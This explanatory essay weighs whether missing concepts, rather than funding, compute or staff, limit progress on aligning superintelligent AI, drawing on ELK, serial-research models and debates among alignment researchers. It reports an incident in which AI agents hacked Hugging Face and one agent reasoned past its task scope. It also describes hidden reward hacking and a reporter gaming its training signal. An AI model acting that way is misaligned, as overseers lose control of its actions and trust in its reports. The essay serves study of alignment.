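# Are missing ideas, rather than money or computing power, what holds back AI alignment?

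## What does it mean to say that ideas, not resources, hold alignment back?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model can score well without doing what the engineers intended. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a recent failure in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, classed the episode as a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added: "However task impossible,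 peers doing it. We should continue."

Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People may be unable to check such a system's work, so methods that rely on human correction could stop working when they matter most. Researchers disagree about what is slowing the search for better methods. Some think the field lacks basic concepts that neither money nor computing power can provide. Others reply that AI advanced through scale and experiment, that alignment can advance the same way, and that AI systems can now supply many of the ideas.

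Part of the disagreement is over what "alignment" means. UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) uses the word broadly in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, where alignment research covers how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, uses a narrower sense. It claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, not counting most efforts to make current models behave. One reply put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, because its author expected many lessons from current models to carry over to stronger ones. Someone who uses the narrow sense can watch every current model improve and still see no progress on alignment, which is one reason the two sides so often misunderstand each other.

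### What a bottleneck is

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI models. A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most, while more of the other inputs adds little. Economists measure this with the elasticity of an output with respect to an input, which is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and everything else stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to model progress in AI capabilities, but it also applies to alignment. Whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how far the other inputs can substitute for it.

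In a toy model, progress P is the smaller of I, the number of promising ideas a field has, and T, the number it can test: P = min(I, T). If the field has 10 ideas and can test 100, doubling its testing capacity achieves nothing, but doubling its ideas doubles progress. If it has 200 ideas and the same capacity, the reverse is true. Which input is the bottleneck therefore depends on the current amounts of both, and can change.

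The toy case also assumes that nobody can turn T into I. If AI models running on more compute can propose good ideas, the two inputs are not separate, and the phrase "ideas, not resources" stops making sense. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat training compute, experimental compute and inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models, including models that help with research) as different inputs, any of which might limit progress while the others go unused. They also allow for a shortage of human labour, if AI agents can do some parts of research but lack the taste for others.

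### What money can buy

Funders can already buy many of the things alignment research usually needs. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a philanthropic funder's grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment theory and experiment. The grant pays for researchers on salaries well above nonprofit norms, for tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models) and for the chips that run small and medium-sized experiments. Of the total, $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much compute it needs.

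UK AISI's £27 million fund, the Alignment Project, chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Its grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a contribution to the fund. Other support comes as computing power rather than cash. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own service for safety research on open-weight models. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British AI safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*.

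Offering a prize is the closest a funder can come to buying an idea directly. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records $75,000 from Open Philanthropy for a contest on the shutdown problem, roughly the problem of designing an AI system that will let people switch it off. But a prize produces nothing if no entrant has the idea or if the judges cannot recognise it. When people say that money cannot buy the missing concepts, they mean that a funder can pay someone to think for a year and still not get the idea.

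In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added that funders cannot tell good alignment work from bad. He wrote that they cannot pay acknowledged geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece and expect great alignment work. He had somewhat more hope, though not much, for separating a credible promise of large rewards to anyone who produces good work from advance payments to people who might produce some.

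### Conceptual and empirical research

The claim that missing ideas hold alignment back is far more plausible for some kinds of alignment research than for others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the work by how other people can judge it. Empirical alignment research involves training, testing or inspecting models, and others can judge it by the results. Conceptual alignment research produces results that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle by the time somebody has to rely on them, so other researchers can only judge it by thinking and arguing about it.

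One of Carlsmith's empirical examples is a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model against the bad intentions that appeared in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The training hid the model's reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted) but did not remove it. Another laboratory can check this result by repeating the experiment. A conceptual example is the 2022 attempt by Kenton and colleagues to define formally what makes a system an agent. A mathematician can check the derivations, but no derivation establishes that the definition picks out the systems worth worrying about.

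Whether an idea counts as conceptual doesn't depend on how brilliant it is. Carlsmith notes that Einstein's relativity, a giant conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, falls outside the conceptual category because physicists could check it by prediction and mathematics. "Alignment lacks ideas" might therefore mean that it lacks brilliant ideas which anyone could verify once they had them, and a large enough search by people or machines might find those. Or it might mean that alignment lacks ideas nobody knows how to verify, in which case a bigger search would only produce more ideas that nobody could check.

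Most projects mix conceptual and empirical work. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems by debate, with two models arguing opposite sides in front of a human judge, and Carlsmith counts that early work as conceptual. Today a team can tell one model to defend the true answer and another to defend a false one, then count how often an uninformed judge chooses correctly. Working out what the results imply about superintelligent debaters again requires conceptual argument. Resolution announced at its launch that it would deliberately alternate between the two, using theory to explain experiments and new experiments to test the theory, so that it could use each to catch false progress that the other misses.

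### Four different claims

People who say that ideas are the bottleneck may mean any of the following, and they often slide from one to another:

- **Compute:** more computing power would not help.
- **Money:** more funding would not help.
- **People:** more researchers would not help.
- **Rare people or serial time:** only a few unusual people, or many years of work in sequence, would help.

Money buys compute and labour, so anyone who thinks more funding is useless must also think that the compute and labour it could buy are useless. But more researchers could still help if money can't buy them, since a funder may have cash to spare and nobody suitable to hire. Resolution described something close to this when it named the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams as one of the bottlenecks to spending the available funds. OpenAI instead distinguishes between kinds of research.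 It does some alignment research itself because it thinks that work requires significant compute and access to the most advanced models, and it pays outsiders to explore conceptual approaches in case the dominant methods fail to scale.

The claim that compute is not what holds alignment back would fail if a stuck team got more computing power and then produced a method that worked in settings it was not tuned for. It would gain support if laboratories multiplied their compute and their scores rose while the same basic questions stayed open. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is already evidence against the claim as a blanket statement. The paper describes AI agents working on ten known failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated tools, and warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.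 Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments often need much less compute than research on making models more capable (though trying out different ways of training a model from scratch would need a lot). A laboratory might therefore gain little from extra chips simply because its experiments don't need them.

Money is probably not the constraint if grantmakers have some left after funding everything they find promising. This can change quickly. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 forum post, reported that grantmakers had for several years easily funded the promising people and projects and had money left over, but that money became the constraint within a month or two. A surplus doesn't by itself show that ideas are missing, since a shortage of experienced staff would also leave money unspent. A queue of good applicants doesn't show that the field has the ideas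 it needs, either. OpenAI wrote that its grant to the Alignment Project allowed funding for more projects that reviewers had already judged to be of high quality. Money was therefore limiting the number of projects, but it will take years to find out whether those projects yield new concepts.

For people as a resource, the test is whether adding researchers produces more new ideas that others build on. The claim that missing ideas hold alignment back becomes more plausible if the field triples in size and the number of such ideas hardly changes, but it fails if newcomers keep supplying them. Counting papers doesn't test this, because a growing field publishes more papers regardless of their quality.

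The last claim combines two scarce inputs, rare people and serial time, that call for different remedies. If rare people are the scarce input, a larger field may still help, since recruiting a thousand researchers is one way to find the three who matter. Serial time is harder to get around. It is the calendar time that research needs however many people or machines work in parallel, because each step depends on the one before. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a discussion thread about a post by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, describes problems that seem to require a researcher to work in seclusion for several years. Soares's examples are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. In 1907 Einstein stated the principle that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and he published the field equations in 1915.

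Suppose that a solution takes eight years along any one path, and that each path has an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding. Ten teams on ten paths raise the chance of at least one success from 10% to about 65%, but a solution still takes eight years. Evidence for this claim would be a record in which the important ideas come from the same few people, or arrive after long unbroken efforts that helpers could not shorten. An important idea that an ordinary team or a machine produced in weeks would count against it.

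Something other than ideas or resources could also be holding alignment back. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the main obstacles to automated alignment research are institutional and structural. If that is right, alignment could stall even with plenty of good ideas and chips.

### No help, or little help at the margin

"Resources would not help" can mean that no amount would ever make a difference, or that the next grant or the next thousand chips would make only a small one. Suppose, in another toy formula with invented numbers, that progress equals I to the power 0.9 times R to the power 0.1, where I stands for ideas and R for all resources together. The elasticity with respect to resources is 0.1, so doubling them raises progress by about 7%, and multiplying them by ten raises it by about 26%. Doubling progress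 through resources alone would take roughly a thousand times as much. A funder deciding on next year's budget could fairly call ideas the bottleneck, though a government prepared to spend a thousand times as much could fairly ignore that advice. If the elasticity were zero at every scale, no budget would affect progress.

Großmann defends something close to the absolute version, relying partly on results in computer science. For sufficiently general systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property across all possible inputs. Neither new concepts nor new chips would remove that limit. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results, and that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

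Yudkowsky can sound just as absolute, writing in 2022 that a billion dollars put into AI safety would mostly produce noise that drowned out the little progress under way. That implies an elasticity below zero for money spent the way the field then spent it. Yet Yudkowsky concedes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties it lists is impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky also imagines better-prepared worlds in which half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. This seems to conflict with the remark about geniuses at $5 million apiece, but the text suggests that timing and motive explain the difference. Those worlds started earlier, and Yudkowsky allows that talented people in their twenties with a genuine interest have better odds than a random recruit.

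Carlsmith takes a milder view. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need more conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts without major advances of the kind that can't be tested. On this view, alignment does lack ideas, but paying for AI labour may help find them.

Serious advocates claim that in the years left before superintelligence may arrive, more of the inputs that funders now buy would add little to the conceptual part of alignment work. A critic could refute this by showing that even one input money can buy reliably brings such ideas sooner, without having to show that alignment is easy.

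## Which ideas are said to be missing, and why would scaling not supply them?

The argument that alignment is short of ideas has four steps:

1. Present methods shape a model by having people judge its behaviour, directly or through software that imitates their judgement.
2. People can no longer judge that behaviour reliably once the model is more capable than they are.
3. No known method makes up for the failing judgement, however much data or compute goes into it.
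4. So aligning superintelligence requires an idea that nobody has yet had.

Critics contest every step, and people who accept the conclusion differ over how large the missing idea is.

### Who holds the view

Yudkowsky gave perhaps the bleakest version in September 2021, in an online chat with anonymous guests, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the human range of abilities). One guest asked how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate their work. He wrote that the first reply that came to mind was "I don't know." He saw no way to succeed through hard work alone, and thought people were "very much waiting on a miracle for alignment to be possible at all". By a miracle he meant reality turning out more favorable than his understanding of the problem allowed.

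He still thought resources had some use. A miracle would take time to exploit, so he wanted a group already in place that could run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret, with people he could trust. He also had "a few stupid ideas" to try there. One guest thought the compute and five suitable people wouldn't be very hard to find. On this version of the view, money can't produce the missing idea, but the field would need money to use it.

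Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster describes the missing ideas as simple ones that work robustly in practice. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all of these ideas. He compared them to the ReLU, a function inside neural networks that computes max(x, 0). For decades most researchers instead used the sigmoid, a more complicated function that passes training signals badly through many layers. The comparison is a little awkward for his side, since anyone can test ReLUs by training a network with them. Yudkowsky's answer is that nobody can test ideas about superintelligence so freely, because the first serious failure could kill everyone.

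Nate Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, guesses that the field needs something more like "understanding and mastery" than a few clever ideas. He asks whether each of his colleagues' plans would still work after what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which a system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. His test case is an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define (carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice), and this AI wouldn't have to accept correction. Soares thinks researchers still have basically no idea how to build one that would keep to that goal after the turn. Several of the plans rely on truthfulness, which is much harder to define than diamond.

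Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens today's AI field to alchemy because developers have recipes that yield capable systems but can't tell from a system's numbers how it will behave. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's conclusion that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that attempts to solve alignment directly tend to require a far better understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. The comparison with alchemy is less one-sided than it looks, though, because chemists got their theory largely from experiments such as weighing and burning things.

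### How far human judgement reaches

In the most familiar form of alignment training, people compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Yudkowsky complains more broadly that such training gives developers no general way to put a chosen property inside a system, or to verify that it is there.

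That is a fair description of most training, but developers have other sources of information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues, who in 2022 found directions in a model's internal activity that carry information about what is true, without direct supervision of those internal states. Kraus adds that developers can pause training, check progress, introduce test cases and change course. Natural selection, the book's main analogy for training, had no engineer who could do any of this. Someone still has to recognise bad test results, so these tools reduce the dependence on human judgement but don't remove it.

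Yudkowsky gives two main reasons why that judgement should fail. Human raters make systematic errors, so a model that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned the errors too. And a more capable system's plans may work through mechanisms the raters have never heard of, just as someone in the thirteenth century could see an air conditioner's complete design and still not understand why cold air comes out.

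People often judge work they couldn't have produced, and they can make this easier by breaking a large task into pieces small enough to check or by having other AI systems look for flaws. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast models to review a stronger system's memories, outputs and emails. He also asks why there should be a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one powerful enough to be a point of no return. Without such a break, developers could use each generation to help align the next. Kraus's question seems to me the best reply to this part of the argument, but it shows only that people might be able to judge more than Yudkowsky expects.

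### The guarded vault

One candidate for the missing idea is a way to train a model to report what it "knows" when the people questioning it can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem in unusual detail, using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and people watch the room through a camera.

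The system contains a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would rate highly. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the footage would show nothing wrong. Yet the predictor must somehow represent the swap, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

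The natural remedy is to add a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI ran the vault and people are confident about what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

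| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only the swap distinguishes the two, and developers can't include it in the training data with the right label, because the labellers would be fooled too.

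### Why more of the same data does not help

A little arithmetic shows why scale is no help here. Treat training as weighing two hypotheses, and suppose the labels are all correct:

odds after training = odds before training × (how well the translator fits the labels ÷ how well the simulator fits them)

On every easy case both reporters give the same correct answer, so the ratio in brackets is 1. It is still 1 after a million cases, so the training process ends with whatever bias it had towards one reporter at the start.

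If the labels contain mistakes, more data makes the problem worse. If the footage fools people in one case out of a thousand, a million cases will include about a thousand wrong labels. The simulator reproduces all of them, while the translator is penalized each time because it answers correctly.

A simpler experiment shows when extra data does work. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 study in which researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in a video game, but always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same score in training. Developers can fix this by moving the coin around during training, because they know where it is. The same fix would work for the vault if somebody knew where the diamond was.

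Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for better-informed labels. They imagined a trusted person operating the vault and trying to fool other people. If the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label then exposes a reporter that simulates the observer. But it doesn't expose one that simulates an extremely thorough human who checks all hundred, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on physics no human knows.

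AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, may pick up some kinds of knowledge with much less compute than anything resembling science would need. Christiano and colleagues compare training a better version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could easily take far more compute. Extra compute would then improve both the predictor and the explanations, and people's understanding could lag behind the predictor indefinitely.

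A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the description of the world that would let people make the best predictions. That description might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, and someone would then have to work out which parts of it correspond to the things people care about. This problem is called ontology identification.

Changing what training rewards hasn't solved the problem either. The translator's answers differ between situations that look the same on camera, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows that a reporter can earn that reward by randomising its behaviour.

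All these defeats come from a strict game. One player proposes a training strategy, which is rejected if the other can find a single conceivable case in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they feared that methods which work on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards. The game shows that nobody has a strategy guaranteed to work, but not that real training would produce the human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. In 2021 they saw little reason to think the field was stuck, and hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

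### Where the problem stands in 2026

Nobody has found a training method that is guaranteed to produce the direct translator. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues restated the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, its observations and the hidden facts of its environment affect one another. This let them define exactly what it means for an agent to be honest about something its questioner can't observe. They call it natural for an agent to generalise as the human simulator does, by giving answers that people would evaluate as true. Their impossibility result, like any other, depends on its formal assumptions, and a new idea could be to find one that developers can do without.

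*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a more practical approach, in which developers train a language model under oversight that ranges from poor to good and tell it how good the oversight is each time. When they use the model, they ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. They hope it already has some idea of what such an evaluator would want. But it might instead learn to satisfy the best evaluator it encountered in training, which would make it a more sophisticated human simulator.

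There is also evidence that scale helps with the everyday version of the problem. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of finding out how likely a model takes some event to be: inferring it from a large number of the model's responses, or asking the model for a probability. For the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. Weak models' answers were a much poorer guide. The improvement did not require a new concept of honesty. However, the test compares a model's answer only with its own other responses, so a model that consistently responded as a well-informed human would could do just as well as an honest one.

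### Honesty might generalise anyway

Some critics think developers may not need a guarantee. The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which developers instruct AI agents to prevent a takeover and give them the power to do almost anything, including take over themselves. Developers could trust these agents only if the agents still followed instructions when they had nearly unlimited options, after being trained with few. The post calls it at least plausible that today's ordinary training methods would achieve this by default.

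Christiano has sounded similar at times. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Richard Ngo (2022) recalls asking him which part of the research on latent knowledge was supposed to solve ontology identification. Christiano's main answer was that ontology identification might be easy. Ngo was very sceptical, because he thinks creating and merging different pictures of the world is the hardest part of human thought.

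Soares thinks this optimism assumes the problem away. A system's most dangerous abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as most human technology came from culture rather than genes. A reporter trained alongside the system could then stop tracking the system's concepts just as they became important. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself be very capable, and developers would have to keep it honest through the same transition. The strength of this objection depends on whether abilities jump in that way, which Kraus doubts. For now, "plausible" seems about right for default generalisation, but most people would want much more assurance before handing over that much power.

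### Other candidates

Researchers have named several other missing concepts. One is a solution to the shutdown problem, a coherent description of an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't seek it. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI looked for one and failed. Another is a theory that predicts which goal a system will acquire when several goals fit its training equally well, as with the coin. A third is a common format for concepts, which might let people find "diamond" inside an unfamiliar mind. The alignment researcher John Wentworth suspects that such a format exists as an objective mathematical fact. Soares doubts this, but credits him with working on the actual problem.

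### Does a hard problem need an insight?

If every known method fails, the remedy could still be many small improvements rather than a new concept. One reason to expect a new concept, according to Ngo, is that hard scientific problems are usually solved by insights that their discoverers can explain compellingly. An explanation is compelling in this sense if listeners can see that the idea would be a big insight if true, even if they aren't convinced that it solves the problem. Einstein's principle about gravity and acceleration easily meets this standard.

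Ngo applied this test to the ideas alignment had in 2022. They included Stuart Russell's claim that an AI will accept correction if it is uncertain what people want, and Evan Hubinger's interest in agents that are capable but lack incentives for long-term misbehaviour. Another was that people can oversee a complex task by breaking it into parts. Ngo observed that people already do this whenever they evaluate anything, so the main work is to say *how* to break up the task, and he saw little progress on that. He thought each idea might help if alignment turns out to be easy, but that none was powerful enough if it turns out to be hard. He also warned against the common machine learning practice of trying things until something improves. If the pressure that makes a system intelligent also tends to misalign it, this practice will more often produce proposals whose flaws people can no longer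 spot than proposals without flaws.

The test could reject good ideas. Ngo concedes that Turing machines might have looked like a complicated mess when Alan Turing first described them, and that physicists at first regarded quantisation as a hack to make the equations work. The commenter adamShimi added that insights often look compelling only in hindsight, and that applying the test strictly would rule out the productive mistakes that lead to them. Ngo liked the objection. He mainly wanted researchers to make clear whether they were claiming a solution or just pursuing their best lead.

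Eric Drexler, who has proposed building advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, rejected the comparison with science. In a comment on Ngo's post, he wrote that alignment is an attempt to make something, and that engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many components. Spaceflight was a hard problem, and they solved it without any special insight. But engineers can see that a rocket has exploded, whereas the swapped diamond looks like a success, so Drexler's point holds best for failures that developers can see.

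Ngo himself allows that alignment may turn out to be mostly engineering, and that careful scaling may produce AIs that can solve the rest. He also expects insights to come much more easily once researchers have more advanced systems to study, and suggests that some people continue empirical work while watching for unexpected phenomena. Scaling might therefore help supply the missing ideas by giving researchers new phenomena to explain.

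## Can money and more researchers bring the ideas sooner?

Nate Soares doubts that paying more people to look for the missing ideas would save much time, because alignment researchers don't seem to him to "stack". If they did, quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers would let it finish in about a quarter of the time.

Soares has seen each newcomer with a strong vision set off in a new direction. By his account, Eliezer Yudkowsky's work and Paul Christiano's don't speed each other up, and John Wentworth's arrival didn't help either of them. Assistants and good support staff might double one such person's pace. But Soares tried a few ways of getting several people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and failed. He thinks two such people will seldom want to look in the same place, because the space of possible approaches is so large and people with an intuition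 about where to look are so rare.

Soares sets a high bar. One reader pointed out that no large project speeds up in proportion to its staff, and that nobody expects a million people to build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand would. Another reader partly blamed the field's habits for how little researchers build on each other's work. Academic journals push authors to build on earlier work, while the online forums where much alignment theory appears reward people for inventing their own version. If that is right, funders could get researchers to build on each other's work more by paying them to do it. Soares's failed attempts are some evidence against this, though they were one person's attempts in a very small field.

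### Work that has to happen in order

Some work also can't be shared, even among willing collaborators. Soares illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years, and that people can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people help. Forty researchers could then finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and adding more researchers would save no time.

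Studying how an AI system behaves falls mostly within the 900 parallel person-years, since many people can do it at once. Soares puts the search for the right concepts in the 100 that can't be spread across so many people. In his reading of the history of physics and mathematics, a field often advances when a generation trained on a flawed framework is skilled enough to see the flaws and still young enough to replace it. Three rounds of that would not fit into five years. He therefore objects to alignment work that also makes AI more capable. In his example, if powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the same work finishes all 900 parallel person-years.

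A critic replied that these cases all come from theory, and that engineering speeds up greatly when a country at war puts its resources into it. Soares's side answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that once someone works out how to do it even in principle, the field could absorb an enormous amount of engineering talent. The two sides could both be right about different parts of the work. The important question is how much of the work is serial, and nobody in the exchange had an estimate.

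### How much time could extra people save?

In Soares's most extreme example, every research path takes exactly 30 years to reach a solution, so adding a hundred researchers doesn't bring the solution any sooner. He calls this model crude and grants that real paths differ in length, so a larger field is more likely to have someone on a short one. How much that helps depends on why the lengths differ.

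Suppose the time a research path takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. A researcher then has the same chance of success each year, about 3%, however long they have already worked. With n researchers on separate paths, the expected wait for the first success is 30/n years, so ten researchers cut it to 3 years. Even if they never speak to each other, their expected wait is the same as that of a ten-person team whose work adds up perfectly.

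Now suppose that each path needs a fixed 20 years of preparation, followed by an exponentially distributed search with a mean of 10 years. One researcher still takes 30 years on average. But with n researchers the expected wait is 20 + 10/n years, so ten researchers cut it only to 21 years.

| Researchers on separate paths | Every path takes exactly 30 years | Exponential, mean 30 years | Fixed 20 years, then exponential with mean 10 |
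|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 21 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 20.1 years |

The last column is probably closest to what Soares has in mind, but it isn't much of an argument against spending. Ten people who start today finish in 21 years on average, about four years sooner than a hundred people who start five years from now. If preparation takes most of the time, a funder does the most good by paying early.

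Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, makes a similar case for starting now. He had just returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that posed the latent-knowledge problem. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Developers might then slow down while people looked for new methods, but he expects this to gain months or years rather than decades, and immediate threats to take up much of everyone's attention. AI systems would help, but they too would struggle to divide up the work in so little time.

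Extra researchers might also shorten the preparation. One of Soares's readers argued that someone who can read about a dozen failed approaches doesn't have to spend years finding out why they fail. Soares partly agrees. He suspects that people may only be able to see the approach that works if they grew up with the failures of earlier ones, which would mean that those failures still have to come first.

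### Paying for a better chance

In all these models, every path works eventually. Most research directions probably lead nowhere, and in that case adding people may make success more likely rather than faster. If each path has an independent 2% chance of ever working, the chance that at least one of n paths works is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18% for ten people on separate paths and 87% for a hundred.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the paths succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that no approach can work, and that otherwise each path has a 4% chance. Each path still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of a hundred people succeeds falls to 49%, and adding more people can never raise it above 50%. Christiano thinks much current research has this weakness. He calls attempts to shape how models generalise from their training "very correlated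 with one another", because they would all fail if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. A funder should therefore want researchers who disagree about fundamentals. Soares's visionaries work independently, which keeps their efforts from combining but also makes them less likely to fail for the same reason.

ARC is trying to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. With seven independent projects that each had the same chance, the odds would be better than even that at least one succeeded. But he thinks very few other options compete with ARC, so funders may run out of such projects before they run out of money. He also sees a significant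 probability that if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Researchers who find out that quickly can try several approaches in a decade.

One reader answered Soares with an argument based on heavy-tailed returns, where a few results are worth far more than all the rest. In the reader's simulation, the best result improved roughly linearly with sample size. This holds mathematically for very heavy tails. In a Pareto distribution with exponent α (a smaller α means a heavier tail), the expected best of n results grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). Ten times as many researchers would therefore produce a best result about eight times as good if α = 1.1, but only about three times as good if α = 2. If the value of research followed a bell curve, going from ten people to a hundred would move the best result from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

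Soares's own examples of irreplaceable people, such as Newton and Einstein, suggest that a few people contribute far more than the rest. The reader still conceded that making more bets won't shorten the minimum time each bet needs.

Nobody has really tried putting large numbers of researchers on alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated in 2023 that the world had about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. OpenAI's team for scalable alignment had about seven members. There are also fewer independent approaches than researchers. Soares listed five people with distinct visions, and if each vision has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is less than 10%.

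### Searching under the streetlight

Hiring more researchers brings the ideas sooner only if the new people work on the hard problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that most of them don't. He compares the field to the drunk in the joke who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there.

In his main example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, get short grants. Alice works on the latent-knowledge problem, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and has small but tangible results after a few months. He continues, and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure how much it matters for humanity's survival. After enough rounds of this, most people in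 the field are researchers like Bob.

Wentworth thinks many people also avoid the core of a problem. They glimpse it, see no way to start within a few seconds, switch to something easier and justify the switch afterwards. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in his experience do see ways to start, rather than the fairly typical science undergraduates who arrive through student clubs. He would also keep his recruits mostly apart from the existing field.

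Wentworth says he is taking the streetlight diagnosis as given. His selection model would produce the same crowding if the easy problems were also the right ones, so the crowding alone is weak evidence for the diagnosis. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), labelled the projects of four training fellowships by theme to see where the field is concentrating its work. Counts like these can show which themes are popular, but not whether people chose them because they are easy or because they are promising.

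Better grantmaking could correct at least some of the bias. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a 2021 forum post, describes much stronger vetting, in which a grantmaker might talk at length with an applicant every day for a week instead of holding a single one-hour interview, or spend four days assessing whether one proposal is feasible. Someone who knew Alice's work that well could pay her for a clear account of why she got stuck, or keep funding her if she had the beginnings of an idea. This would take many more expert grantmakers, and they would have to recognise a promising approach to a problem that nobody has solved.

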